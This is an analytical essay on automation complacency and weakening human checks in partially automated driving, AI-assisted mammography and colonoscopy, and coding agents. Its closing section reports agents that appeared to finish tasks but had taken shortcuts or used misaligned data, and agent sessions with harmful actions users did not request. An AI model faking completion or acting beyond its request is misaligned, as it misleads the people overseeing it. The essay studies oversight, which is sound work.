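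Better software may not explain why the third group was less attentive, because those drivers also differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited them for their heavy highway driving, and their training stressed the system's benefits more than its limits. They also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. Reagan and colleagues write that the updates "likely influenced" behaviour, but in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan said the team couldn't say for sure whether the differences between groups came from the software.

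The second position is easier to defend. The first two groups each used Pilot Assist for only about three hours in total, and their results are mixed. In weeks 3 and 4, people who drove after the first update did more eating and grooming with Pilot Assist than the group before them, but they handled their phones less and kept at least one hand on the wheel.

The trial is better evidence that people pay less attention with partial automation than without it, although some differences within groups were not statistically significant. An earlier IIHS article, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that signs of disengagement more than doubled over a month with Pilot Assist, but it adds little independent support because it came from an earlier analysis of the first group. Adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering, had smaller and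 less consistent effects.

Drivers can be more distracted with Pilot Assist and still be safer, because the car handles some hazards itself. Over the whole month, drivers in the third group were distracted about 17% of the time driving by hand and 32% of the time with Pilot Assist. Suppose they missed every hazard that appeared while they were distracted and caught all the others. Pilot Assist would then make them safer if the car handled more than about 47% of hazards on its own, since the remaining 53% of 32% is about 17%.

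This calculation may be too pessimistic, because people tend to look away when the road seems quiet, or too optimistic, because the hazards the car can't handle may be the most dangerous ones. Reagan and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer.

### Learning to satisfy the warnings

The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), looked at how people respond when a car checks their attention. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, switched on.

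At the time, Autopilot measured attention by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a prompt to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added warning sounds, then finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The 14 drivers received 3,858 warnings and were locked out 16 times, though 12 of the lockouts involved the same driver.

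Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Video recordings suggest that drivers became less attentive over this period, so the fall in escalated warnings would be misleading on its own. Around the first reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. They also looked away from the road and did other things more often. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to nudge the wheel.

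The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention too, because in about half the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The researchers examined behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after them, so the study doesn't show how attentive people were for the rest of the trip. Tesla also changed the car's software several times, and the researchers did not try to measure the effect of those changes.

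The study therefore can't show whether people are less vigilant with better automation, but it shows how quickly they adapt to a measure of vigilance. Mueller found the results somewhat encouraging because they show that reminders can change behaviour, but she said better safeguards were needed to make sure drivers became more attentive.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each Ford hit a stationary vehicle at over 70 mph at night. Investigators found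 no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car just before either impact.

The Ford driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's touchscreen, and the NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation. Moments before the crash, the car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the stationary vehicle, which suggests an attentive driver could have done the same. The driver of the stationary car, who died, was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed to the crash.

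The Philadelphia crash is harder to attribute to automation. The Ford driver was impaired by substance use, was probably using a phone, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB listed overreliance on BlueCruise as one of several causes that may have interacted. Impaired and speeding drivers in cars without automation also hit stationary vehicles, so this case can't show how much difference BlueCruise made.

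The investigation produced clearer evidence about how Ford checked drivers' attention. A camera in the car tracked the driver's eyes, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

In a news release, the NTSB (2026) noted that drivers using BlueCruise could also switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. It called for federal performance standards for driver-assistance systems, including standards for how they monitor drivers.

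The crashes also show why a car's average performance can be misleading. A car that handles most hazards by itself may still be poor at handling the kind that killed these three people. The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night when the car was traveling at highway speed. The only remaining protection was the driver, who had probably had little practice at intervening.

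### From two operators to one at Uber

Drivers in the car studies decided how attentive to be, but at Uber's self-driving unit the company also decided how many people should watch. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Before September 2017, every Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. That September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. According to the NTSB report on the crash, Uber said that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do, and that having one person per car let it run more test cars.

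When Uber cut the crew from two operators per car to one, it combined reduced checking with riskier use. With the same number of operators, a company can then have twice as many cars on the road, each with half as many people to notice a problem. But the case does not clearly show risk compensation for better automation, because the improvement Uber cited was a better tablet, and the NTSB did not report that the company had cut the crew because the cars were driving more safely.

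The record may still have made the change seem safe. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the automation on.

The operator spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break and without incident. On the last lap, she looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

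The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it changed the label. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid harsh reactions to false alarms and give the operator time to take over.

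Uber had weakened several safeguards that might have made up for one another:

| Safeguard | Before the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | Always on |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed by one second, with no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No delay, and hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
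| Second operator | None since autumn 2017 | In the passenger seat |
| Camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Automatic alert to the operator and a report to a supervisor |

Volvo later simulated how its standard braking system would have responded. The system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have performed worse.

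These safeguards were substitutes in the sense used earlier. Uber made an attentive operator more valuable by switching off Volvo's braking and delaying its own, and then removed the second operator, who could have helped keep the first attentive. The NTSB described the second operator as both another chance to notice a hazard and a reminder to the first to do the job.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used camera recordings to identify 18 operators who had violated its phone policy. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. But supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, and once operators worked alone, nobody else was in the car to report one. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

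The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of automation complacency or taken effective steps against it. It also concluded more generally that operators become more complacent, and more likely to miss a failure, as automation improves. The crash is consistent with that conclusion but is not a test of it, because nobody measured how attentive Uber's operators were when its software was worse.

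### How Tesla changed its monitoring

Tesla is a more direct example of a company easing its demands on drivers as its software changed. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can change lanes and obey traffic signals, but Tesla says drivers must remain fully attentive. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) describes a Twitter exchange in which someone suggested that drivers with over 10,000 miles on FSD should no longer get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and promised an update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, looked into the plan.

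Experience with a driver-assistance system is a questionable reason to stop checking a driver's attention. In the Volvo trial, two of the three groups became more distracted as they got used to the system. A driver who covers 10,000 miles without a serious crash has also learned little about how often such crashes would happen, since Americans drive tens of millions of miles for every road death.

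Later in 2023, however, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

By December 2025, Tesla had relaxed its monitoring of at least some drivers. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* reported that a driver using a new version of FSD, v14.2.1, noticed that they could look at their phone "for an extended period of time". Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked Musk whether drivers could text while using this version, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Nearly every US state bans texting while driving. A month earlier, Musk had told shareholders that the company would soon be comfortable with drivers doing other things at the wheel.

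Tesla believed its software had improved and let drivers pay less attention, which resembles deliberate risk compensation. Musk's statements show that Tesla made the change, but not how much safer the new version was or how much less drivers watched the road.

Tesla has also removed the employees who at first rode in its robotaxis to monitor them and could intervene. Musk announced in about January 2026 that cars in Austin would run without these monitors, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). The change seems to have taken much longer to reach the whole fleet. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the Austin service now appeared to be fully autonomous.

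In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later, NHTSA said it was in contact with the company and evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) noted that the car also lacks the mirrors and brake pedal that vehicles normally need. A passenger who notices a mistake can't take over the driving, so the car's design removes the human check.

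Removing a monitor is not necessarily a lapse in vigilance. A driverless taxi service is supposed to work without one, and the insurer could reasonably stop reading letters once its model made fewer errors than its clerks used to miss. Removing the monitors from Tesla's cars is reasonable if the cars have become comparably reliable.

US regulators had opened several investigations by late 2026, but none had forced Tesla to restore the monitors. NHTSA began an inquiry in October 2025 into 2.9 million cars with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that FSD might not detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. In October 2026, the agency was reviewing a petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles, that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe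 into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

Some drivers pay no attention at all. In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Department of Transportation to act after NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He also asked whether the monitoring still worked if a driver blocked the camera. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who posted videos of themselves playing games or typing on a laptop, including one who claimed to have beaten the eye-tracking camera.

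The videos show that people can defeat the safeguards, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because owners post clips that are striking. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that European regulators had already approved FSD by then, using a safety file that Tesla asked them to keep confidential.

### Do the cars crash less?

The best evidence against a large offset comes from systems that step in only when a crash is close, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies in which vehicles with crash-avoidance systems of this kind had significantly fewer crashes of the relevant types than vehicles without them. The results are based on real crashes, so they already include any extra risk that drivers take because they feel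 protected. Any offset was therefore too small to cancel the benefit.

This fits the conditions for risk compensation drawn from research on seat belts and racing. Drivers don't notice emergency braking on an ordinary trip, and it doesn't free them to do anything else. Partial automation is noticeable all the time and makes it much easier to use a phone. An organization might therefore lose less vigilance with an automatic check that runs in the background than with a model that visibly takes over a clerk's job, though nobody seems to have tested this.

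No comparable evidence shows that partial automation reduces crashes. One reason is that the technology was still rare during much of the research. Only about 4% of registered US vehicles had both adaptive cruise control and lane centering in 2022. Investigations of fatal crashes can't provide that evidence, because they leave out trips on which nothing went wrong.

Crash reports are also incomplete. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn about crashes involving partial automation and how many they report. For example, Ford's system for sending data from its cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. A company that collects better data may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

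Tesla claims that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, argues that FSD's record is getting worse. It counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and says that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

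Part of the increase may come from riskier use. City streets, which are harder to drive on than highways, rose from 36% to 42% of miles driven with FSD, according to Tesla reports cited by the blog. But if crashes did grow faster than miles, this shift can't explain the whole increase. Highway crashes rose by 160% even though highways made up a smaller share of the miles, so the highway crash rate must have risen too.

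Less attentive drivers could be responsible, but so could new users, since Tesla gave North American owners a 30-day free trial of FSD in late 2025. The software may also have become worse at some tasks. The blog's figures can't separate these causes. They also don't show whether the cars are less safe than human drivers, because a car can crash more often than it did last year and still crash less often than the average driver.

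The evidence on Tesla's driverless service is thinner still. Motorhead reports that robotaxi crashes also grew faster than miles driven, and that remote operators intervened five times. If so, Tesla has moved some of the monitoring to remote operators rather than ending it. Waymo, which has carried passengers without a human driver for much longer, has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons are a reason to doubt that removing the monitor must make a service dangerous.

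Neither company's figures measure what the human monitor contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the same software on the same roads, with and without a monitor, and counting the crashes that the monitor prevented. A comparison with ordinary drivers can show that a driverless car is safe enough to use, but the car could still be less safe than it was with a monitor.

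## Clinical AI

Hospitals can sometimes measure what a human check contributes, because a disease that a doctor misses usually becomes apparent later. In breast screening, radiologists look for cancer on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If they clear a woman and she is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening, the programme can count it as an interval cancer. Some interval cancers grow too fast for anyone to have caught them earlier, but if radiologists became less vigilant, the number of interval cancers should rise.

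Screening programmes also track sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists used software long before the current generation of AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to re-examine. American regulators approved the first one in 1998, and by the early 2010s US clinics used CAD for most screening mammograms.

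Early experiments were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. They spotted the cancer in 32% of readings without CAD and 42% with it. They also would have recalled more of the women without cancer, 17% without CAD and 24% with it.

Large studies of everyday practice found no such benefit. Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD, and reported in 2007 that specificity fell, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and sensitivity did not clearly improve. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without CAD and found about the same number of cancers per thousand. Radiologists who read mammograms both ways caught 83% of cancers with CAD and 90%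 without it. Automation complacency could explain the lower rate with CAD if radiologists searched less carefully outside the marked spots, but the women in the two groups may also have differed.

The software's many false marks probably made it less useful. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, it made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, screening a thousand women would produce about 2,800 marks, nearly all of them false, because ordinary screening finds about five cancers per thousand women. A radiologist who got used to dismissing marks would gain little from the few correct ones.

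European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so computer-aided detection (CAD) raised the possibility of replacing one of them. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say whether one radiologist with CAD was as accurate as two.

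### When the AI is wrong

Unlike CAD, which only marked places to look, newer systems suggest an answer, and in several experiments researchers have deliberately made that answer wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, and showed them a rating for each from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

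When the suggestion for a mammogram was right, the least experienced radiologists rated it correctly 80% of the time, the moderately experienced 81%, and the very experienced 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 20%, 25% and 46%.

The experiment had no readings without AI, so it can't show how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. A hospital also wouldn't buy an AI that is wrong 30% of the time. The result is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead experts, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

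Experience gave more protection in another experiment, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when the AI raised a false alarm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

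Training physicians in how AI fails does not seem to be enough to protect their diagnostic reasoning from its errors. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

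Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. The published counts give the physicians' results separately for when the model was right and when it was wrong.

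| | Decisions | Physicians right at first | Physicians right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The AI's advice led physicians to change many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But when the AI was wrong, the physicians' detection rate fell from 0.52 to 0.34. If they had kept all the right answers they abandoned for wrong advice, their final accuracy would have been 85% instead of 83%, so this loss offset about 16% of the possible gain. The AI alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, more often than the physicians were with its help.

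When physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers seemed well supported, so physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, it is worrying that checking the sources, as a careful user would, did not protect these physicians.

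Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found that the radiologists gave them too little weight, which they attributed to radiologists underestimating the AI's accuracy. In their later fact-checking experiment, people mainly overestimated themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 raised physicians' diagnostic scores only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with tasks closer to patient care found a modest improvement.

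Doctors who ignore good advice would therefore benefit from a better model only if they noticed the improvement, but noticing it could also make them more likely to accept the bad advice that remains. None of these experiments varied the model's quality, so they can't show how large either effect would be.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen have raised this rate in trials. Sánchez reports that it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial with 685 patients.

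The earlier example of doctors who found fewer growths without AI comes from a Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres installed AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, AI use was assigned by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations that 19 doctors, each with experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed without AI in the three months before and after it was installed.

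The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres had AI to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the centres had AI, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it.

If the fall is real, it also weakens the evidence for AI from earlier trials. In the second period, the AI seemed to add about three points compared with examinations on days without it, but it added nothing compared with the doctors' earlier work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the control groups had already got worse at working unaided.

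The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study had no data on how long they spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

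The fall was also uneven. The rate for five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change within the margin of error. The centre with the highest rate at the start fell the most. A high figure that is partly due to luck tends to drop the next time anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

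A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure similar to the adenoma detection rate but without the need for a laboratory to confirm what the growth is.

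| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a fall of up to about five points, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The result for the less experienced group is less certain because three of its doctors did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

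The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, lower attention or motivation would explain it better than a loss of skill. Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite are consistent with this explanation. Doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and people reading mammograms became worse at finding cancers when they expected AI support.

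Other follow-up research is mostly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved with practice in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI later performed better than those trained without it, but their study covered only six people. Even a temporary loss of skill could matter to a hospital, because it would be worst on a day when the AI was unexpectedly out of service.

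### Fewer readers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) addressed the question that research on CAD had left open. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

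Sánchez summarizes the trial's earlier results on workload and cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
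| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in reading workload | – | −44% |

Cutting 44% from two readings per woman leaves an average of about 1.12, so roughly one woman in eight still had two readers. This large-scale reduction in checking caused no measured harm.

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers became more common. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48).

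The gain in sensitivity is a little harder to interpret because it comes mostly from additional cancers found at screening, some of which may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Interval cancers are a better guide because doctors found them without the screening AI. None of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

### Planned reduction and unplanned complacency

Other radiologists have checked less without a rule telling them when to do so. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for the two readings of a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%, so the radiologists may have become more reluctant to flag anything as well as less thorough. The mammograms contained far more cancers than usual, and the effect on reading time depends on the setting. In another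 study the paper mentions, radiologists took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without it.

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists followed a fixed rule for second readings. Any mammogram with an AI risk score of 10, the highest, required two readers, however busy the clinic was and however long it had been since the AI's last mistake. This kept the most checking where cancer was most likely. It also made departures from the protocol easier to spot, because anyone could compare the number of readers with the score.

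The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. An analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.1 without, enough to show that detection had not fallen. They then waited for the interval cancers to see what screening had missed in each group. A clinic that had dropped its second reader without a trial would have known how many cancers it found, but not how many it would have found with two readers. MASAI's control group provided that comparison.

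The trial measured only the combined result of radiologist and AI, so it does not show that each radiologist stayed as attentive as before. Someone reading alone may have searched less carefully outside the AI's marks, with the marks making up for it. A hospital could reasonably care only about the combined result as long as the AI keeps working. Complacency might also take longer than 20 months to develop, and radiologists in a trial may take more care than they would in routine work.

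The doubt about control groups in colonoscopy trials could also apply to MASAI. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and using AI had made them less careful without it, standard reading would look worse in the trial than it was before they used AI. The Polish results make this worth checking, although no evidence from MASAI suggests it happened.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. A manager who saw only the first pair of figures might conclude that the remaining readers were less necessary, even though the new version was no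 better at flagging the cancers they missed.

### The time saved and the errors left

MASAI measured how much less screen reading radiologists had to do, but its results do not show how they used the time. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said that they could "focus on other clinical tasks", which might shorten waiting times. Screening programmes also have other uses for the time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that many already lack radiologists and that recent guidelines recommend screening younger and older women as well.

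With 44% less reading per woman, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women. At MASAI's rates, a programme that used to screen 1,000 women would then find 11.4 cancers instead of 5.0 and have 2.8 interval cancers instead of 1.8, though the figures would depend on how common cancer is among the additional women. Total misses would rise, as they do when the insurer gives its model more letters, but comparing totals is misleading here because the additional women had no screening before. Most of the cancers found in them are a clear gain. If the hospital instead used the saved hours to justify employing fewer radiologists, it would have fewer people to call on if the AI failed.

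Little is known about how many hospitals track an AI's errors once it is in use. In their 2024 joint guidance, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warned that automation bias can weaken people's ability to oversee these tools. Hospitals may not follow such guidance in practice.

Sánchez describes a discouraging case in which hospitals were already using a model to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested how well it separated patients who had sepsis from those who did not. It scored 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Routine use had not revealed this. A doctor can notice that a warning about one patient makes no sense, but finding out that the warnings are poor in general requires records of many patients, including those the model did not flag.

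Breast screening programmes are unusual in already having such records, since they can link mammograms to later diagnoses. But the information arrives slowly. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared more than three years later. A hospital that installed a new version every year would replace each one before its results arrived.

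## Code review and AI agents

Software teams discover their mistakes much sooner than hospitals do. A faulty change can fail a test within minutes or break a website the same afternoon. But coding agents improve faster than clinical AI and produce far more work for people to check.

### How people oversee a coding agent

Suppose the insurer asks an agent to change the program that calculates payouts. An employee describes the goal, sets the agent's permissions and may ask to approve a plan first. The agent asks before running certain commands, such as those that delete files, and the employee can interrupt it at any time. The agent submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before merging it into the main program. Automated tests check whether the program still gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to test. After release,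 engineers watch for errors and can revert, or undo, the change.

These checks catch different errors. An employee who reads every command may stop the agent from deleting customer records but won't learn whether the new payout formula is right.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh divide oversight of AI agents into steering the agent beforehand, monitoring it as it runs, and auditing the result. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. Some agents seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it.

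They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. This fits the flight-simulator studies in which people monitored more reliable automation less well.

### Approval fatigue

When an agent keeps asking for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. The user is trying to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time, and every request interrupts the job. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. Companies train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could shape later models.

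The largest measurement of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes the company's own alternative to manual approval. It reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This figure does not prove that users are careless, because someone who read every request would also approve 97% of them if 97% were safe.

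Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. If the command's timing was not randomized, part of this decline could reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful.

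Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human approval alone stopped 143 dangerous commands, but adding it to the automated check would have stopped only six more, so the two safeguards are close substitutes here. People refused about 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

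The experiment used obviously dangerous commands. A developer may do better where the danger depends on something the automated check can't know, such as which customer is about to need a file. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

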